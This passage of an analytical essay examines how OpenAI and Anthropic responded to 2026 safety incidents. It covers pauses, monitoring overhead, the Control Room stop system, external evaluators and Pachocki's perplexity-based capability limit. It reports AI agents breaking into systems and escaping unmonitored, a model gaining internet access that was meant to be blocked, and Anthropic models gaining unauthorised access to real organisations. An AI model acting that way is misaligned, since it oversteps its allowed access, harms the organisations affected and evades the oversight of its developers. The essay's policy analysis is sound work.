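| Hold on the largest training run | Unclear, probably both |
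| Limited access to the strongest cybersecurity functions | Critical threshold |

The incident caused the broadest stops, while the threshold mainly caused narrower restrictions on Astra. August 2026 is therefore weaker evidence for the framework than it first appears, since OpenAI might have done much less if it had seen the same test results without the incident. The incident had also already forced OpenAI to begin rebuilding its research systems, so part of the response to the threshold was under way before anyone invoked it.

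Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, had no part in the break-in, so the agents responsible ran on models below that level. As with Silicon Valley Bank, the damage occurred before the trigger was reached.

OpenAI presents the episode as evidence that its framework worked, helping it spot new abilities and plan a response. The Next Web was more critical, reporting that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company underestimated what the model could do. It also reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, a change the company described as streamlining. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that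 put growth before safety. These allegations have not yet been tested in court.

### What the responses cost

OpenAI's figure of roughly 20 percent for monitoring applies only to the computing it monitors, which is used to run a model and produce its output. Reinforcement learning also needs computing to update the model afterwards. If a run takes 1,000 units of computing and 600 of them go to producing output, monitoring adds 120 units, or 12 percent of the total. Without more machines, a ten-week run would take about eight days longer.

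On those assumptions, monitoring a whole ten-week run adds less time than the two-week pause did. The overhead varies a lot between kinds of work and may fall, as it did for Anthropic's narrower filters.

OpenAI lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. The largest run was on hold for at least the ten days between 18 and 28 August, and the company hasn't said when the hold began. It also delayed Astra's release but never published the original date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. It cites "great cost" to its research but gives no figure.

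Customers also bore some of the burden. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user could review the flagged action and continue, but if a company's own software was calling the model, the task would stop.

### Pauses that no level required

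OpenAI's broadest pause of the year came less than three weeks after it began releasing Astra. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, citing OpenAI's November post on managing risk, reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, which means the pause lasted until about 1 October.

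No capability threshold required this pause. OpenAI paused because of something a model had done, while its framework ties its levels to what models are able to do. Still, the pause was closer to the framework's "halt further development" than anything the company did when a model reached Critical.

In the same month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model's successor. Exame (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes the decision to the new model's worse results in safety tests. The framework's conditions for release may well have required the decision. But withholding this version didn't stop development, and by late November OpenAI's published graph of training progress included a GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

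Anthropic had its own incidents in 2026, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its policy still had no cyberattack threshold that could have required these measures.

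Later, Anthropic also delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. If so, this is an unusual case of a leading developer slowing down without an accident prompting it. Anthropic's policy promises two delays, neither of which has a fixed length.

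### Graduated steps, improvised

Sorted by severity, these responses would make a decent graduated rule. A developer could start with monitoring that adds 20 percent overhead, then pause any work that fails a security check, interrupt one kind of training for two weeks, hold back its largest run, and finally stop all training and testing of its top models for 11 days. A company has taken each of these steps and stayed in business. Before 2026, nobody could have said with much confidence that a leading AI developer could pause and do the same.

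The companies didn't take the steps in that order. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped a whole category of work, then reviewed it piece by piece and restarted whatever met the new rules. In September it again began with a broad stop. New Zealand used its alert levels in much the same way: it moved quickly to the highest level and came down more slowly. Starting with a broad stop is sensible when something has already gone wrong and nobody knows how far the problem extends. But a graduated rule is meant to make an emergency less likely by requiring action earlier, while conditions are still getting worse.

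None of the steps was specified in advance either. In June 2026, an engineer at OpenAI could not have looked up which training runs would stop after a break-in or what conditions had to be met before they resumed, and so had little reason to prepare for a pause. Outsiders had no written rule to hold the company to. The pauses show that OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to give up several weeks of work under heavy press pressure, when OpenAI was also already admitting fault. It is still hard to say how they would respond to a worrying test result alone.

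OpenAI has since formalised some of what it had improvised. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, it described in *Control Room* a new system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself fails.

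Control Room can stop a single job, and that precision matters more than its speed. In July OpenAI had to halt a whole class of research and then sort through it, so its smallest workable response was already quite large. A company that can stop one run in under a minute can reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

Outsiders still need to be able to see whether the company uses these tools. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work with its internal systems. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of work that the company held back in August. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators access like that of employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)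 quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

### Pachocki's common limit

Pachocki proposed a different kind of trigger on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants the leading developers to agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and to stay below it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. They would name the required improvement in advance. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

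He would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm,

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. The probabilities in the table follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

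| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model that OpenAI tried on open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | New mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The steps look small compared with the changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which value. He wants a general measure for that reason. A test for cyberattacks can't detect a danger nobody has thought of, but perplexity at least shows that a model has moved into an unfamiliar range.

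The proposal also fills a gap in OpenAI's rule for Critical, because developers would decide the condition for restarting before anyone reached the limit. Their engineers would then have something definite to build.

Meeting that condition may be hard. *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published in September, called for voluntary slowdowns until developers share safety standards. The online commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* reads him as ultimately relying on AI systems to do the safety research. If those systems must be more capable than the limit allows, the limit would hold back the research needed to lift it.

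### Problems with the measure

Perplexity measures the results of pretraining and misses most of what developers do afterwards. Pachocki himself lists this among its weaknesses, and it is serious enough to defeat a limit based on perplexity alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that on OpenAI's graph GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The large improvement between them came from reinforcement learning and other later training, and a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of it.

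Companies also divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better on any per-token measure. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. If the first company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. With a limit at 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

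Outsiders can't yet verify the published scores, because they come from OpenAI's private code. Mowshowitz still welcomes the scores, as do several people at METR whom he quotes. One of them, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, since developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing.

Pachocki did not give a value for the limit. As Exame points out, the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is his guess at where new abilities might appear, and he did not announce any agreement between companies or any rule in force in his essay.

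### Successive thresholds

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is to limit how far the most advanced AI can surpass people, though the limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Their second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the demonstration would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor the model.

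The response at each threshold is to wait until the safeguards are proven. The spacing of the thresholds determines whether this is a graduated rule. With a single threshold at 0.68, a developer would train freely until it had to stop for an unknown length of time. With thresholds at 0.74, 0.71 and 0.68, each requiring a monitoring test that the developer had known about for a year, it might face three short waits. Because perplexity changes continuously, developers could even adopt a slope like a harvest control rule and cut the size of each new training run as the score approaches the limit, though neither proposal goes that far.

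Altman and Brockman want the standard to apply across the industry because, they say, OpenAI's September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and the company didn't know whether rivals were applying comparable standards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports their argument that shared rules would let developers be careful without losing ground. Anthropic cited the same problem when it dropped its promise to pause. A shared limit would address it only if all the leading developers joined and could check each other's compliance.

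InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. OpenAI also didn't say what a developer may do while it waits. If the developer can keep selling its existing models and improving them with further training, it could sustain the wait, but capability would keep rising in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. If it can't, the wait is much closer to the halt that OpenAI avoided in August.

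NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman describing the proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot". *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit can be binding even if it is later changed. US regulators raised some of their capital thresholds in 2013, and banks had to comply with the old ones until then, although those thresholds were numerical and the banks did not set them.
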